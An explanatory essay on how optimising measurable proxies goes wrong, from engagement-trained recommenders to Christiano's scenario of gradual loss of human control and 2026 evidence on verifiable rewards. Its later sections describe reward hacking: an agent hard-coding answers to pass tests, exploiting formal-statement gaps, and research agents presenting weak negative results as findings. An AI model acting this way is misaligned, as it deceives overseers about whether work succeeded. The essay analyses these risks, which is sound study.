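The mechanism is less certain than the rise. Luo and colleagues could not look inside the ranking system. The share of celebrity entertainment in people's feeds rose by only 0.6% in the following eight weeks, compared with 3.9% for games. They expected the largest effect among people who had previously seen a moderate number of celebrity videos, and the averages were consistent with this, but the differences between groups were not statistically significant. Seeing a favourite celebrity might also have made some people fonder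 of the app. A better test would show the reminders to two groups and exclude one group's responses from the training data.

If the explanation is right, changing what people see is not enough to correct a system that keeps learning from their behaviour. The ranking system still scored the campaign's videos by viewing time, likes and shares, none of which went up when someone put the phone down and slept. To pursue the campaign's purpose, the company would have had to change the objective, limit late-night use directly, or keep people's responses to the videos out of training. The researchers did not measure sleep or well-being, so some people may have enjoyed the extra viewing and come to no harm.

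Users who try to correct a ranking system by clicking face a similar difficulty. Some people deliberately engage with authors they think a platform is suppressing. Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata (2026), in *Can Users Fix Algorithms?*, surveyed 100 users of such platforms, and 32 said they had engaged with or avoided something to influence other people's feeds. In their mathematical model, a system with little data on a minority's tastes shows everyone popular items. If enough other users click on a niche item, the system learns to recommend it to the people who want it. If they click too much, the system treats them as people who like it. A successful protest also benefits a platform that wants engagement, because every protest click is engagement. Unlike the sleep campaign, this kind of protest aims to make the system recommend more of something, which clicks can express.

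### Is every substitute another proxy?

All these methods only replace one proxy with another. A survey answer, a return visit, a judge's preference and a high score on written criteria are all different from being glad a year later. A system that optimises any of these measures hard enough will find cases where scoring well does not serve the goal. A company therefore cannot hope to find a measure that it can maximise without watching the results.

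Proxies differ in how soon and how badly they fail. Star ratings can distinguish a half hour the viewer enjoyed from one they regretted, but watch time can't. A combination of measures is harder to exploit than any one of them if they have different errors. For example, a misleading title raises clicks but lowers ratings, so a system trained on both is rewarded less for using one. The benefit shrinks when the measures miss the same things, which may be true of predicted survey answers and engagement.

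A measure can also be useful without being a training target. YouTube withholds some survey answers from training to check its predictions, and a company could do the same with the year-later question. It could randomly assign people to two ranking systems, ask them after a year whether they were glad, and never train on the answers. Choosing between two systems once a year optimises for the answers far less than adjusting billions of weights to them every day, so they should remain a better guide. They would also help the company apply Neth's rule of maximising a proxy until things get worse, by giving it some way to tell when things had got worse.

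Sigerson and colleagues likewise conclude that nothing can replace a well-run long-term experiment, but they list systems that change during the test as an unsolved problem. A ranking system that trains on new clicks every day will have changed a great deal by the time its users answer. The company would learn how people felt about a year of different versions, but would still have to guess how they will feel about the current one.

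## Will machine learning favour goals that are easy to measure?

If most organisations face the same choice as the owners of the video app, between clicks available today and answers available in a year, machine learning will speed up work towards measurable goals more than work towards other goals. In *What failure looks like* (2019), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argued that people could gradually lose their influence over the future as a result.

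### From trial and error to loss of control

Christiano gives the example of convincing Bob to vote for Alice. A campaign could try many messages and keep the ones that work, or model how Bob reacts and search for the message with the best predicted result. Neither method would help Bob work out whether voting for Alice would lead to the kind of society he wants. No score shows whether the campaign has helped him do that, so somebody has to understand the question and reason about it. The table gives Christiano's other examples.

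| Easy to measure | Hard to measure |
|---|---|
| Persuading someone | Helping them find out what is true |
| Making someone feel less uncertain | Increasing what they know |
| Raising the life satisfaction people report | Helping them live good lives |
| Reducing reported crime | Preventing crime |
| Increasing wealth on paper | Increasing real control over resources |

The goals on the left are already easier to pursue. Machine learning widens the gap because it can try far more options. Suppose messages vary in how persuasive they are and in how much they help people think, and both qualities follow a bell curve. A campaign that tests ten messages and keeps the most persuasive one gets a message about 1.5 standard deviations better than average. If a language model writes a million messages and another model predicts people's reactions perfectly, the best one is about 4.9 standard deviations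 better than average. (Real predictions contain errors, so the gain would be smaller.)

A person has to read the messages to judge which is most helpful. If that judgement correlates at 0.3 with how much a message really helps, the person's favourite out of ten will be only about 0.5 standard deviations more helpful than average. Nobody can read a million messages, so the language model's extra output is of little use for this goal.

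Christiano expects this difference to change what steers society. At present, people have a lot of influence over the future by thinking and talking about what they want. He thinks their reasoning will become weaker relative to systems shaped by trial and error. People will use proxies for what they care about, such as a company's profit as a proxy for the value it provides, and for a while they will be able to correct the proxies that fail. Eventually the economy will become too complicated for anyone to understand, and correcting proxies will itself be left to trial and error.

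Clarke (2020), in *Clarifying "What failure looks like"*, gives several reasons why people might not stop using systems that pursue easily measured goals. One reason is competition. A police chief who gives up software that lowers reported crime will have worse figures than other chiefs, even if the software does harm. Companies that profit from a proxy will lobby against limits on it. Because the official figures keep improving, people will disagree about whether anything is wrong. If AI does most of the work of doctors and lawyers, few people will train for those jobs, and society will lose the skills it needs to go back. Finally, the systems themselves could make stopping harder. For example, software rewarded for a low number of complaints could discourage people from complaining.

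Clarke gives an example from before machine learning: CompStat, a system American police departments use to track crime and police activity. Its figures affect officers' pay and promotion. In one year, reported crime in New York was down 80%, but officers said in interviews that the real fall was about 40%. These figures come from a podcast, so they are only a rough guide. People eventually discovered the misreporting. Clarke thinks similar problems would be harder to discover in machine learning systems because their workings are more obscure.

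The outcome Christiano has in mind may not look like a disaster. As Clarke reads him, people could be better off than today but have little say in the future, because their values would be only one of many forces shaping it.

### Dantzig's diet and other objections

*Critiquing "What failure looks like"*, a 2019 post by grue_slinky, compares machine learning with the simplex algorithm for linear programming, which finds the best combination of quantities within fixed limits. The mathematician George Dantzig invented the algorithm in the late 1940s. He used it to plan his own diet and told his wife to serve whatever the computer recommended. The answer included 500 gallons of vinegar. When he removed vinegar from the list of foods, the computer recommended 200 bouillon cubes a day. After several more attempts, Dantzig settled for a common-sense diet. grue_slinky concludes that people try a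 new tool on everything, quickly notice where it fails and stop using it there.

Dantzig could read the menu before anyone ate it, but commenters replied that machine learning systems often act without anyone's approval and make subtler mistakes. The history of clicks gives some support to both sides. YouTube noticed that clicks were a poor guide to what people watched and switched to watch time, but watch time had a less obvious fault, since it included viewing that people regretted. Dantzig's example is also much smaller in scale than the world Clarke takes Christiano to be describing, in which AI runs a very large part of the economy, as no earlier tool has done.

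The critic also saw no particular evidence of the process by the end of 2019, although machine learning was already widely used. Defenders pointed to Russell's claim that social media algorithms make their users more extreme, and to biased software. Clarke cites crime-prediction programs, which American police departments kept using despite their bias against people of colour because they were a cheap way to meet targets. But Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, questioned this example in a comment on Clarke's post, saying he wasn't sure that people who thought it through would prefer more crime, higher costs and the biases of human officers to using the programs.

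A further objection is that there is little reason to single out measurability, because machine learning has other limitations that could also make progress uneven. Economists can easily measure a country's GDP, for instance, but have at most a few hundred figures for it, too few to train a large model. Machine learning was also weak at working out causes. One reply was that these other weaknesses will probably shrink as models improve, whereas even a very capable model needs some measure of success to train on.

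The argument is also in tension with itself, because a system that understood the world broadly enough to manipulate a regulator or hide a crime wave could probably also follow a vaguely worded goal, as people do every day. Defenders can answer that a system may understand a goal without pursuing it. If training has rewarded a system only for measurable results, it may keep pursuing them in new situations, even if it could describe perfectly what people wanted.

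### Could AI help people correct course?

Carl Shulman, another researcher, doubted that the world would stay for long in the condition Christiano describes, and expected it to tend towards one extreme or the other. In the comments on Christiano's post, he wrote that people with fairly well-aligned AI, meaning AI that mostly tries to do what they intend, would immediately use it to build better-aligned AI, and would largely undo problems such as Facebook manipulating users to get clicks. If people had already lost the power to do this, he expected them to go on to lose nearly all control.

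Christiano was more optimistic than his post suggests. He replied that he thought the most likely outcome was that people would solve the problem well enough to avoid catastrophe, and that he was describing what would happen if they didn't.

They also discussed how long a simple proxy could keep working. Christiano thought developers could stop AI from killing people by training it to produce results that look acceptable on video. Shulman reminded him that he had earlier warned that a system judged by video might tamper with the camera. Christiano answered that a weaker AI could probably recognise the early signs of tampering, so this safeguard would fail only quite late.

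Another commenter pointed out a weakness in Shulman's plan. If the AI that people use to repair other AI has slightly wrong goals, its repairs may be wrong too. How well the plan works may therefore depend on how easily people can check the repairs.

### Rewards that need no audience

Verifiable rewards, the scores from automatic checks, provide a training signal for language models much as clicks do for advertising systems, with the advantage that they don't need an audience. At a click-through rate of 1.2%, a company has to show about 83 million advertisements to collect a million clicks. With enough computers, it can test a million attempts at programming problems overnight. The score also depends on the work itself, not on anyone's reaction to it, so flattery and misleading headlines don't raise it.

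Wei proposed in 2025 that the easier a task is to check, the easier it is to train AI to do it. He calls this the verifier's law, and predicts that AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to check. A sudoku takes a long time to solve but only moments to check. By contrast, anyone can think up a new diet in seconds, but it takes years to find out whether it is healthy.

The difference between these tasks isn't entirely fixed, because people can make some tasks easier to check. An answer key makes a competition maths problem trivial to mark, and a good set of tests saves a programmer from reading somebody else's code. Both take work to prepare, but then a computer can use them to score any number of attempts.

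Wei's main example is AlphaEvolve, a Google system that proposes solutions, scores them and tries to improve on the best. One problem it worked on was finding the smallest hexagon that can hold eleven hexagons of a given size. AlphaEvolve doesn't need to learn anything that would help with other problems, because a good answer to this one is valuable in itself. Wei expects AI to have a "jagged edge", performing much better at tasks that are easy to check. This is close to what Christiano predicted, but Wei finds the prospect exciting.

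Wei supports his law by observing that AI has solved most of the benchmarks people have proposed, but he also says that benchmarks rarely become popular unless they are easy to score. There are therefore few hard-to-check tasks for comparison, and AI might have done well on some of those too. The law is also difficult to disprove, because a checkable problem that AI fails to solve might turn out to be impossible.

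### Mathematics in 2026

Mathematics has gone much as Wei predicted. In *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful*, Taylor (2026) describes an OpenAI system that by August 2026 had proved new results, with proofs that anyone could check. OpenAI had been giving its models open problems for more than a year. The company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, says in The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* that after one upgrade, answers to long-standing questions began to arrive one after another in a single Slack thread.

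Pachocki's explanation, however, begins with prediction rather than verifiable rewards. He thinks the best guide to progress is how well a model predicts the next piece of text, which it learns to do before any reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning then helps bring out what the model can do. OpenAI measures prediction by log-perplexity, the average of the same logarithmic loss that trains a click model, with the next piece of text in place of a click.

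The model behind the original ChatGPT scored about 0.99, and the one that began solving open problems scored about 0.76. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, the typical probability the model assigned to the correct next piece of text rose from about 37% to 47%. Pachocki said nobody could have known in advance that a particular score would bring particular abilities.

Language models complicate Christiano's argument. Predicting text is about as easy to specify as predicting clicks, and training models to do it has given them abilities that nobody wrote into the objective. People could use those abilities for goals that are hard to measure as well as for easy ones, though it is unclear how well the abilities carry over.

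### How far the gains carry over

Progress on well-defined tasks has recently sped up. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, examined internal data at Anthropic from August to October 2026. It estimated that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. METR warned that its index measures tasks that are easy to verify, so it may exaggerate the improvement. Outsiders can't examine much of the basis for the estimate because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

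Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. They cite an experiment they helped run, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), which gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished research papers. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on running the model, additional computing for experiments, and full internet access. The researchers who wrote the two papers then reviewed the results as they would a submission to a leading conference.

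The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the reviewers rejected both papers, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents proposed research directions much like those of the original authors, but tested them on small or artificial datasets and presented weak negative results as real findings. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half of the $3,000 unspent.

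The agents failed partly because they couldn't act on bad feedback, not only because they lacked feedback. They had other AI tools review their drafts, and the reviews raised many of the problems that the human experts later found. Across dozens of rounds, no review recommended acceptance. The agents responded by adding caveats to their findings instead of changing their approach. They also broke strict length limits, which a computer can check instantly.

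In *Cognitive Dark Matter*, Mineault, Griffiths and Escola (2026) offer an explanation that would fit this. They propose that AI's abilities are uneven because some mental functions are hard to infer from behaviour, which gives a model little to learn from. Their examples include monitoring one's own thinking and changing approach when necessary. A finished research paper, for instance, shows little of the dead ends the researchers abandoned or how they knew when to stop. If this is right, better checks on finished work might not be enough to teach AI to do research.

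The experiment covered only two papers, and the reviewers knew that AI had written the submissions. The reviewers may also have preferred their own approach to the question. A second run on one of the papers, using an OpenAI model, had nearly all the same problems. But the main runs used Anthropic's Opus 4.8, and both companies have since released stronger models, so the result may be out of date.

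Data from everyday work at OpenAI show fast progress on less tidy tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that between March and October 2026, the share of research tasks that agents completed on their own rose from 23% to 46% for two-to-four-hour tasks and from 13% to 35% for four-to-eight-hour tasks. The table gives success rates for different kinds of work, including some from TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*.

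| Kind of work | Estimated success rate |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Writing code to run and serve models | 25% |

If success depended only on how easily work can be checked, coding would have one of the highest success rates and communication one of the lowest. One possible explanation for the different ranking is that the coding tasks were harder in other ways, which would support the critic's point that measurability is only one limitation. Another is that people judge summaries less strictly than programs, because a program with a mistake may crash. Success rates are also difficult to verify for work that is hard to check.

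Benchmarks can also overstate how well AI does real work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) used benchmark scores to estimate how long a task AI should complete 80% of the time, then compared the estimate with OpenAI's and Google's own data. The estimate was 33 times as long as OpenAI's data showed and 41 times as long as Google's showed.

In METR's original chart, task lengths doubled every four months. At that rate, a 33-fold gap is about 20 months of progress. Naam argues that the gap is widening, because the tasks AI could handle inside OpenAI lengthened much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied. His comparison doesn't show that checkability is the cause, because real work also tends to involve unclear instructions and unfamiliar systems.

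METR has begun to test judgement directly. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's time horizon chart with longer and more open-ended tasks. One task was to score philosophical arguments, and models did worse at it than people, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models continued to improve exponentially on some of METR's measures, but they were weaker at tasks that required judgement than at coding.

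The evidence from 2026 therefore supports the first part of Christiano's argument better than the rest. AI is improving fastest where computers can check its work, but it is also improving at work they can't easily check. None of these studies tests whether people are losing the ability to correct course.

### When AI games the check

Even an exact check is only a proxy for what its author wanted. A coding agent that has to make a program pass ten tests could write code that recognises the ten test inputs and returns the expected answers. The program would pass every test but fail on any other input.

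Agents become more likely to exploit flaws in a test suite as they improve. Suppose a weak agent discovers a flaw in one attempt out of 1,000. If it makes 16 attempts at each problem during training, the chance that any of them will exploit the flaw is only about 2%. A stronger agent might discover it in one attempt out of 20, which raises the chance to 56%. Each time an exploit earns a high score, training makes it more common, so the same test suite becomes a much worse guide to whether the program works.

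In June 2026 the team behind the Qwen models reached a similar conclusion about coding agents. Takase's *The Verification Horizon and the Anchor That Doesn't Move* (2026) quotes its finding that "no fixed reward function can remain effective" as a model becomes more capable. The team's remedy is to keep improving the check along with the model.

Proof checkers are much harder to fool than test suites, but they only confirm that a proof establishes the given formal statement. If somebody leaves out a condition when translating a problem into formal language, the statement may be trivially true, and a system can earn the reward without solving the original problem.

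Qwen's remedy resembles the repairs Christiano expected to work for a while, in which people notice that a proxy is failing and replace it with a better one. He worried that this would become too hard for them. Taylor, who runs an AI company, argues that the ability to check AI systems is already falling behind what they can do, and calls for public, standardised testing tools.

AI could help write better checks, which would make more goals measurable. But designing a good check requires judgement about what people want and how a system might get around the check. Newsroom America reports that when METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, its staff considered none of the evaluations useful.
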